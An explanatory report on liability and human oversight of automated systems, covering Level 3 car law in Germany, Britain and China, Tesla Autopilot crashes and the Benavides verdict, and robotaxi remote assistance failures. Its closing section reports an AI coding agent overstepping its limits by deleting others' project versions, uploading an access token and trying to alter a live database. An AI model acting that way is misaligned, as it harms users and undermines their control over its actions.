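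Under German law, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to people injured in a crash even if the keeper was not at fault, and a defect in the automation is generally no defence. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without waiting for a decision on who hesitated. The driver is also liable unless she proves that she took proper care, because the law presumes that she was at fault. To help settle disputes about fault, section 63a requires the car to store its position, the times when the system was in use and any takeover requests.

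### Britain's immunity until the time runs out

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* takes a different approach. It calls a person who sits in the driver's position while the car drives itself the user-in-charge. That person can't commit an offence through the way the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. The immunity doesn't cover the person's own condition, so a drunk user-in-charge can still be prosecuted. These provisions were still not in force in May 2026.

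The immunity lasts until the end of the transition period, which runs from the takeover request to the moment by which the user must have assumed control. The Act does not set the period's length in seconds, but the government must set requirements designed to ensure that it is long enough for the user to prepare and take over, and that anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the request. During the period, the car must keep driving safely and legally. When the time is up, it must signal again and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

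The user regains her immunity if the car does not deal safely with her failure to respond. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also divides the burden of proof. The user normally has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not run out, and her proof will often depend on the car's data. If she argues instead that the car dealt unsafely with her failure to respond, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove her claim beyond reasonable doubt.

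The Act also protects users who do respond. A user who takes the wheel commits no offence if a crash results from what the car did before she took over, provided that she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. Suppose she takes over two seconds before a crash that the car's earlier driving has made unavoidable. A rule that blamed whoever held the wheel would make her what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

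The company behind the system takes on part of the responsibility. Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer, with general responsibility for keeping the car safe and legal while it drives itself. The government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a traffic infraction.

### One crash under two laws

A car is driving itself at 60 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway when heavy spray shortens the range of its sensors. The car sends a takeover request. The driver is watching a film on her phone and does nothing. After four seconds, her seat vibrates. After 10 seconds, the hazard lights come on and the car starts to brake. It stops in its lane about five seconds later. A van hits it from behind, and the van's driver breaks a leg.

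In Germany, the van driver can claim from the stopped car's insurer without proving fault, although a court may reduce the award if he was following too closely. The woman who was watching a film is probably liable as well. She had a duty to take over immediately but, according to the log, did not react for 15 seconds, and watching a film does not excuse the delay. If she had fainted without warning, she could probably rebut the presumption of fault, but the keeper would remain liable and the insurer would still pay.

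Under the British rules, she has lost her immunity because the transition period had ended by the time the car stopped. The Act treats her as the driver, but it does not treat the car's behaviour as hers if she did not cause it. To convict her, the prosecution would have to show that her own inaction met the definition of an offence, such as careless driving.

Suppose the car could have reached an empty hard shoulder but stopped in the middle lane instead. In Britain, this could restore the driver's immunity, because the car may not have dealt safely with her failure to respond. In Germany, it would give the insurer a reason to seek its money back from the manufacturer, but the driver would still have breached her own duty.

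The laws also differ if the crash happens earlier. If the car hits something seven seconds into the request, while it is still driving itself, the British driver has immunity even if she heard the request and kept watching the film. The German driver may already have hesitated too long. German law therefore gives drivers more reason to respond quickly, though its deadline is less clear.

The van driver's compensation in Britain would be a separate matter. *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability*, by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that an earlier act, from 2018, confirmed insurers' role in compensating victims of crashes involving automated vehicles.

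### China's draft law and its ruling on assisted driving

China may move responsibility further towards carmakers. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reports that the government appears inclined to make the carmaker liable for violations and crashes while a Level 3 system is active. Read literally, the rule would cover the film-watcher's crash if it happened before the system switched off, because the car was still driving itself while she ignored the request. It would give carmakers a strong reason to make takeover requests hard to ignore and to ensure the car stops safely. It would also give drivers less reason to respond, unless the final law requires them to.

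Chinese courts treat Level 2 assisted driving very differently. In 2026, the Supreme People's Court published a ruling that a drunk man who had switched on an assisted-driving system was still the driver. The two positions are consistent, since responsibility follows the role that each system assigns to the person. But a driver who mistakes a Level 2 system for a Level 3 one will also be wrong about who is liable, so the mode confusion that TNO studied is a legal risk as well as a physical one.

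### Human oversight without a deadline

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of systems, and its rules on human supervision are far less specific. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run a power grid, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard its output and stop it. They should also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

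Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support those people. They must also monitor the system and keep any automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

Neither article sets a response time or requires anyone to measure how quickly supervisors respond. A single response time would not suit every system, because a recruiter can take a day over an application and a grid operator may have less than a minute. But an organisation could appoint a well-trained supervisor with full authority to stop the system and still send alerts too late to act on. A regulator could object under Article 14 that such oversight is not effective, but it would have to work out how much time was enough.

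Type-approved cars are largely outside both articles, because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle laws. The European Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

The EU has also postponed these duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products.

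### What the new product liability rules add

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, will matter more to carmakers in the near future. Manufacturers were already liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, and the new directive makes clear that software counts as a product. Manufacturers can also be liable for a defect that arises after the sale if it comes from an update or from the lack of a safety update they could have supplied.

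Injured people often can't prove what went wrong inside a complex system. Under the directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

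Under the second presumption, the figures in the UN regulation could help an injured person establish a defect. If the log shows that the car began to brake just six seconds after the request, with no severe failure, the van driver could argue that it broke the 10-second rule and should therefore be presumed defective. He would still have to show that the defect caused his injury. Even a car that met every requirement could be defective, because compliance isn't a complete defence.

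The film-watcher's failure to respond would not reduce what the manufacturer owed the van driver for a defect, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when a third party also contributed to the harm. If the film-watcher were injured herself, a court could reduce her claim because she was partly at fault.

### Why carmakers have paused Level 3

These rules now affect few drivers. Mercedes-Benz and BMW obtained German approval for Level 3 systems, but according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, both companies announced in early 2026 that they would drop the systems because of high costs and low demand.

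Liability is a plausible third reason, but the evidence for it is weaker. In its point on liability, the parliamentary report's summary describes the split of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the greatest challenge for wider use, along with fitting national law to the EU's AI rules. But a later point, based on studies and industry opinion, describes the lack of internationally harmonised rules and standards as the greatest obstacle, because companies can't sell enough cars in Germany alone to make the systems profitable. Both points explain why the market has not grown, but neither is the reported reason for the two withdrawals.

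The timing also counts against liability as the main cause, since both companies launched their systems after Germany's basic rules on keepers and drivers were in place. Liability could still have made the systems more expensive, because a manufacturer has to include the crash payments it expects in the price, and the new directive may increase those payments. But the limits on use seem enough to explain much of the weak demand, especially since buyers still could not sleep while the system drove.

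## Tesla's attention warnings and a jury's division of fault

A driver using Tesla's Autopilot has to watch the road constantly, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system. It combines adaptive cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. A car at this level may drive into something it has not identified as a hazard, without sending any alert. Autopilot therefore also sends alerts about the driver's attention, so that the driver is already watching when a hazard appears.

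### How the car checked for attention

For years Tesla's Autopilot used steering torque, the slight turning force that a hand puts on the wheel, to gauge whether the driver was paying attention. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* calls this a proxy for attention. A driver watching the road with a very light grip may get a false alarm, and one reading a phone with a hand resting on the wheel may get no alert. Tesla later added checks using a cabin camera.

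If the car sensed no hand on the wheel, it showed a message on the screen and then sounded chimes. Automotive Fleet reports that a driver who kept ignoring the alerts could "strike out" and lose Autopilot for the rest of the drive. This penalty gave drivers a reason to respond, but a driver who satisfied the torque check never faced it.

### Crashes by drivers who passed the check

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after several cars using it had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022) quotes the agency's early findings. In crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, every car detected hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds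 before impact. Nine of the eleven cars gave no attention alert before the final minute.

The investigation grew to cover 956 reported crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) excludes about half of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those 211 crashes killed 14 people.

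For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these results:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least 5 seconds to respond, more than an attentive driver would have had in Tempe. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. Yet some drivers crashed while meeting Tesla's own test of engagement.

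Another 111 cars left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently without meaning to. Turning the wheel firmly enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. This is the kind of mode confusion TNO's researchers describe. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened within 5 seconds of the override, which left drivers very little time to notice the mistake.

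NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak monitoring of the driver with few limits on the system's use. The other systems it tested let drivers adjust the steering by hand and then resumed lane-centring automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control.

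These findings can't show whether Autopilot causes more crashes than ordinary driving. NHTSA collected data on crashes, but not on the far more numerous occasions when a chime made a driver look up. Tesla doesn't learn of every crash either, because it mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police report. The crashes are still good evidence for the agency's conclusion about the attention check, because the check isn't measuring attention if a driver can meet it and still fail to react to a visible truck for 5 seconds.

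### The recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars in the United States that had Autopilot. Electrek (2024) reports that Tesla did not agree with the agency's findings but agreed to add alerts, which it did through a software update. The recall report, which Teslarati quotes, lists more prominent visual alerts, a simpler way to switch Autosteer on and off, and additional checks when drivers use it outside controlled-access highways or approach traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention eventually lose the use of Autosteer.

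Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars and the agency's preliminary tests. Tesla said owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and the agency wanted to know why Tesla hadn't included them in the recall.

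When the agency tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). If so, a driver could restore roughly the old timing by taping over the lens. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Transport Topics in *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix* that Tesla had tried to do as little as it could get away with.

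NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, nearly 99 per cent, by January 2026. That figure counts software installations and doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road more. The inquiry meant to answer that question appears to have still been open in early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began.

### The crash in Key Largo

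On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was severely injured.

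Neither McGee nor Autopilot braked at the junction. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. When a driver activated Autopilot, the car's screen showed prompts to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, and the car could sound warnings if the driver's hands were off the wheel. None of these concerned the junction ahead. McGee also probably did little to trigger an attention alert, because he was steering with one hand while he searched for the phone with the other.

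Her estate and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera that checked whether he was watching
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately and had misled them. Their lead lawyer told the jury that even the name Autopilot showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash*. The judge's pre-trial opinion mentions a 2016 Tesla video that opens with text claiming the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Marquette Law School notes that the footage later turned out to be staged.

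Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash and had admitted responsibility from the first day. According to Quimbee's summary, Tesla relied on the warnings in the owner's manual and the prompts on the screen. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the three features were not customary then, and that automatic braking for things outside the lane would have made cars brake for phantom threats and risk being hit from behind. Uber gave a similar reason for delaying its test car's emergency braking.

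Under Florida law, courts consider whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. They judge the design by the knowledge available when the company made it. The Chamber's point about industry custom is stronger under the first test than under the second, because a feature can be uncommon and still be a reasonable alternative. Its point about phantom braking doesn't apply to geofencing or to a camera that watches the driver.

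A camera might still have been too slow. At 62 mph the car covered about 28 metres a second and would have needed about 55 metres to stop, even with hard braking. If McGee needed 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, an alert had to sound at least 3.5 seconds before the impact. A camera that waits three seconds before alerting the driver would have helped only if he had already been looking down for at least three seconds at that point. Geofencing did not depend on his reacting to an alert, although he could still have reached for his phone while driving manually.

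### The verdict in dollars

On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation, according to the law firm WSHB.

Under comparative fault, a jury puts a value on the harm and divides the fault among those who contributed to it, in percentages that add up to 100. In this case Tesla owed only its own percentage of the compensation. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's payments, from which the full values follow:

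| | Value of the harm | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | about $129 million | $42.6 million |

McGee's 67 per cent share of the $129 million in damages comes to about $86 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs, so they keep whatever he agreed to pay and can't collect any shortfall from Tesla. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party contributed to the harm, so on the same valuation Tesla would have owed the full $129 million.

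The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Comparative fault doesn't reduce them because they concern only Tesla's conduct. They brought Tesla's total to about $243 million, nearly twice the jury's valuation of all the harm, although the jury had assigned Tesla only a third of the fault.

### What the 33 per cent measures

The percentage compares two parties' fault in one crash. A jury can consider how far each party fell short of what the law required and how much that contributed to the harm, but it has no formula for combining these factors. Another jury could hear the same evidence and choose 20 or 50 percent, and each percentage point in this case was worth about $1.3 million in compensation.

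The 33 per cent figure is a share of fault, not a measure of causal responsibility or the chance that a better design would have prevented the crash. The crash wouldn't have happened if McGee had watched the road, and if the plaintiffs were right, it wouldn't have happened with a better design either. Both can be fully true, but the jury's percentages had to add up to 100. The figure also differs from the dairy operator's score in Douer and Meyer's model, which doesn't account for whether anybody broke a duty.

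The jury also assigned a share of the fault to Tesla as a whole, without separating the engineers who chose the torque check from the people who chose the name Autopilot. That share can't be applied to another Autopilot crash, where the driver may have had a different view of the road or a later version of the software.

### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

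Much of the dispute there concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the award has no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But a company can behave very badly and still be less at fault than a driver who ran a stop sign, so the driver's 67 per cent share of the fault doesn't settle whether Tesla should pay punitive damages. The argument that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible is more relevant, as is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's claim that the car met every industry standard of its time.

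Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The effect of that limit depends on whether it is based on Tesla's own share of the compensation or the full value of the harm. Three times Tesla's share is about $128 million, which would cut the punitive damages by $72 million, while three times the full value is about $387 million, well above what the jury awarded.

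In September, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers disputed that such awards discourage innovation, arguing that they give companies a reason to build safer products. In November, Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

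### An override in Texas

A crash in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026 looked similar at first. A Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and drove into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police he had been using the car's automated driving. The system was Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which does more than Autopilot, including obeying traffic signals, but like Autopilot requires the driver to watch throughout.

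The driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, according to car data cited in the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed, on a street with a 30 mph limit. The data support Tesla's account that the driver, not the software, made the car accelerate.

A jury gave Tesla a third of the fault in McGee's case even though he, like the Texas driver, had pressed the accelerator. The plaintiffs could argue that Autopilot had encouraged him to look away and could not adequately detect when he did. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) reports that the Texas driver said he had switched the system on while changing the music and then passed out. If that is true, a better attention alert probably would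 not have helped, because he could not have responded to it, and the design question is whether the car should have obeyed a fully pressed accelerator on a residential street.

Investigators have not yet determined a cause. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter in July, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

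## Robotaxis that ask remote staff for help

A robotaxi has no driver to alert because it runs at Level 4, where nobody in the car has to watch the road or take over. But the car can still encounter a situation its software can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure. It then sends a question to an employee in an operations centre, who looks at the car's camera images and replies.

The industry calls this remote assistance. The employee, usually called an agent, gives the car information or advice. The car stays in control and checks whether it can follow the advice safely. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Gerardo Interiano (2026) compares the agents who support his company's driverless lorries to the dispatchers who advise human drivers. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, accelerates and brakes from a distance.

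The robotaxi company Motional described a typical request in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating the industry:

1. The car comes across unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point and stops.
2. It sends an agent a description of the situation and a proposed plan.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blockage.
4. The car checks its surroundings again and moves only if the way is clear.

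Some tools come closer to remote driving. Tesla's staff may take direct control of a robotaxi as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

Waymo's remote agents don't monitor any car continuously, according to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026). An agent answers one car's question and then waits for the next request, which may come from a different car. This avoids the long, uneventful watch that Vasquez failed to keep in Tempe, but the agent starts each request knowing nothing about the car or the street. Waymo told Markey that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average. It also said that a car may ask even when it could confidently proceed, and that the car usually settles the question itself before the agent replies.

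### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars still sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and the checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

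Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But their requests for confirmation came in faster than agents could answer, and the delays added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The cars made about one such stop for every four or five dark signals they crossed, though some may have been stuck in traffic rather than waiting for an answer. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure may include some cars more than once.

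Somebody had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases, and first responders moved at least two of the cars. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation where the power cut had started.

City dispatchers also had trouble reaching Waymo by phone. They made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo eventually suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

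A robotaxi that stops at a dark junction to wait for an answer from remote staff protects its passenger but can endanger a patient in an ambulance behind it.

### Why the requests arrived together

An invented fleet shows how few agents a company needs on an ordinary day. The average number of busy agents is

cars × requests per car per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600.

If 1,000 cars each send one 30-second request an hour, about 8 agents are busy on average. The company needs a few more than that, because requests sometimes bunch together by chance. The standard queueing formula for call centres gives these results, assuming that the cars ask independently and that requests vary in length:

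| Agents on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 34 seconds |
| 12 | 18% | 1.4 seconds |
| 15 | 3% | 0.1 seconds |

With 15 agents, the service looks almost perfect. But if a power cut made each car send a request after every six minutes of driving, or ten per hour of driving, answering promptly would keep about 83 agents busy. The 15 on duty could answer only 1,800 requests an hour, fewer than two per car. If cars stood still until they got an answer, each would spend about 27 minutes stopped for every 6 minutes of driving. At any moment, about 820 of the 1,000 cars would be blocking a junction or a lane.

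On an ordinary day, one car meets a road closure while hundreds of others need no help, so the total number of requests stays fairly steady. A power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once. Staffing for the average is then not enough, even with a comfortable margin for random variation. Employing 83 agents every day would leave about nine in ten of them idle on ordinary days, and they would still need six minutes to clear the queue if all 1,000 cars asked for help at once.

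Waymo had about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. If each request took 30 seconds, these agents could answer 2.8 requests per car per hour. The real capacity may be quite different, because Waymo doesn't publish the average length of a request and some of the 70 agents also deal with collisions and the police.

One advantage of a shared cause is that a single answer can serve many cars. After the power cut, Waymo began updating its whole fleet to give cars information about regional outages and let them cross dark junctions more decisively. This in effect raises the threshold for requesting help during an outage, which should prevent many needless requests but also removes a check on cars that misjudge a junction.

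Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its agents are. If they have too much to do, it brings in more agents, transfers requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Unlike Waymo's update, which only helps in power cuts, this method should work whatever causes the overload, even if nobody has foreseen it. But it can't immediately remove a car that is already carrying a passenger.

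Neither remedy helps if the cars can't reach remote staff. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that a local power cut could also bring down all wireless communications, leaving robotaxis without remote assistance. He and a colleague have called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff.

Two safety researchers, Missy Cummings and Phil Koopman, want companies to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025). Their proposal is reasonable because a company that tests 20 cars can answer every request for help promptly without learning whether it could do the same for 1,000.

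### Senator Markey's inquiry

Markey wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) sets out what he learned:

| Company | Where the agents work | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
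| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

These delays measure how long data take to travel, not how long a car waits for a person. Markey had asked for the average and longest time between a car's request and a person's response. Waymo's "matter of seconds" came closest to answering him, but an average over millions of miles would barely change if cars had to wait far longer on a single afternoon.

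The report treats network delay as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. A tenth of a second matters little when a car has already stopped for remote help. The long stoppages in San Francisco lasted at least 1,200 times as long as the extra delay to Waymo's agents abroad.

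Markey also objected to those agents' qualifications. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they must hold a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo says that it trains them on the road rules of the places they serve, tests their English, checks their driving records and gives the most complex tasks to agents in the United States. The other companies require an American licence, though Motional makes an exception for a few employees who can't get one because of a physical disability.

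Aurora's agents work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of the companies published evidence on how either schedule affects the accuracy of agents' answers.

All seven companies declined to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it would reveal little about the cars' performance, because the cars settle most questions themselves. That is a fair objection to measuring a car's autonomy by the number of requests, but nobody can judge whether a company has enough agents without knowing how many requests they get, particularly in the busiest hour. A regulator could inspect those figures in confidence.

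Waymo also withheld its internal procedures and any record of incidents that remote assistance had contributed to. It pointed to an outside audit that it had announced in November, a month before the power cut (Waymo, 2025). The auditors visited a remote assistance centre, examined the training and found that the programme followed industry best practice. Their approval evidently didn't guarantee enough capacity for a citywide emergency.

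Senator Edward Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). His office said he would also introduce a bill to set standards for remote agents' location and qualifications and for network delay, and to require reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

### A wrong answer in Austin

An agent's advice can be wrong even when it isn't late, as an incident in Austin, Texas, shows. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped there to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

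An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent an agent the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, and nobody was hurt.

In his report, Markey asks whether the agent held an American licence and whether the agent saw outdated pictures because of a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so the use of overseas staff doesn't explain this mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

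All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. This is plausible when an agent suggests a path, because the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. In Austin, however, the car requested a fact from the agent because its software couldn't determine it with confidence, so the software couldn't reliably check the agent's answer either.

### Who answers for wrong or late advice

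The agent in Austin had role responsibility for answering correctly, and probably a good deal of causal responsibility, since the car had stopped and set off again only after the agent answered "No". Whether the agent deserves blame depends on facts the NTSB hasn't reported, such as how clearly the pictures showed the bus. Waymo assesses agents on handling time and accuracy, and immediately bars those who make mistakes from live work until they have retrained. If that pressure led the agent to answer too quickly, Waymo shares the blame.

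Waymo also decided how the car would respond to the answer. A wrong "No" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed the car briefly. Waymo could have required a second agent to confirm a "No", or programmed the car to stay put for as long as its software calculated that an active school bus was likely. It had good reason to be careful, because a month earlier it had recalled 3,067 cars to update their software after similar incidents.

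Late advice is harder to blame on an agent than wrong advice. In San Francisco, the agents could have answered every request correctly and still left hundreds of cars stopped. A fleet's operator decides how many cars and agents to use, and the software's developer decides how often a car asks for help and what it does while it waits. Waymo does both jobs, but Nuro supplies its driving system to carmakers and ride services. After a similar failure there, the operator could blame the software for asking for help too often, and the developer could blame the operator for employing too few agents.

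Some state rules cover remote agents. Zoox cites a California regulation on training them, and Nuro says the state's motor vehicle department reviews its California agents and adds them to Nuro's permits. Such rules may reduce wrong answers, but better training can't shorten a queue of 800 cars. Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance.

Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the companies call them, and that what matters is whether the car and its remote driver are safe together. Calling agents drivers would strengthen the case for requiring American licences. It could also make an agent personally answerable for a traffic offence by a car that she saw for a few seconds and could not steer. Legislators who adopted Koopman's view could avoid making the agent a moral crumple zone by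 making the company liable for the whole arrangement.

Some of the burden currently falls on people who work for neither the operator nor the developer. The Stanford CIS scholar argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising robotaxis. According to KQED, city governments have little power to refuse because they don't control how companies deploy the cars. By then, San Francisco officials were also asking about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July 2026.

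## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

An AI coding agent is a program that writes and changes software on plain-language instructions, reading and editing project files and running commands on the user's computer. A wrong command can delete work or publish a password, so many agents first show a permission prompt with the proposed action and wait for the user to approve or refuse it. The user can take as long as she likes, because waiting delays only the agent's own task, whereas a robotaxi waiting for an answer may block a street.

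Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Fixed rules trigger these prompts, whether or not the agent is uncertain.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described incidents inside the company in which the agent, while pursuing a user's task, went further than the user intended. In one, it misinterpreted an instruction and deleted other versions of a project from a shared server. In another, it uploaded an engineer's access token, and in a third, it tried to alter a live database.

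### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

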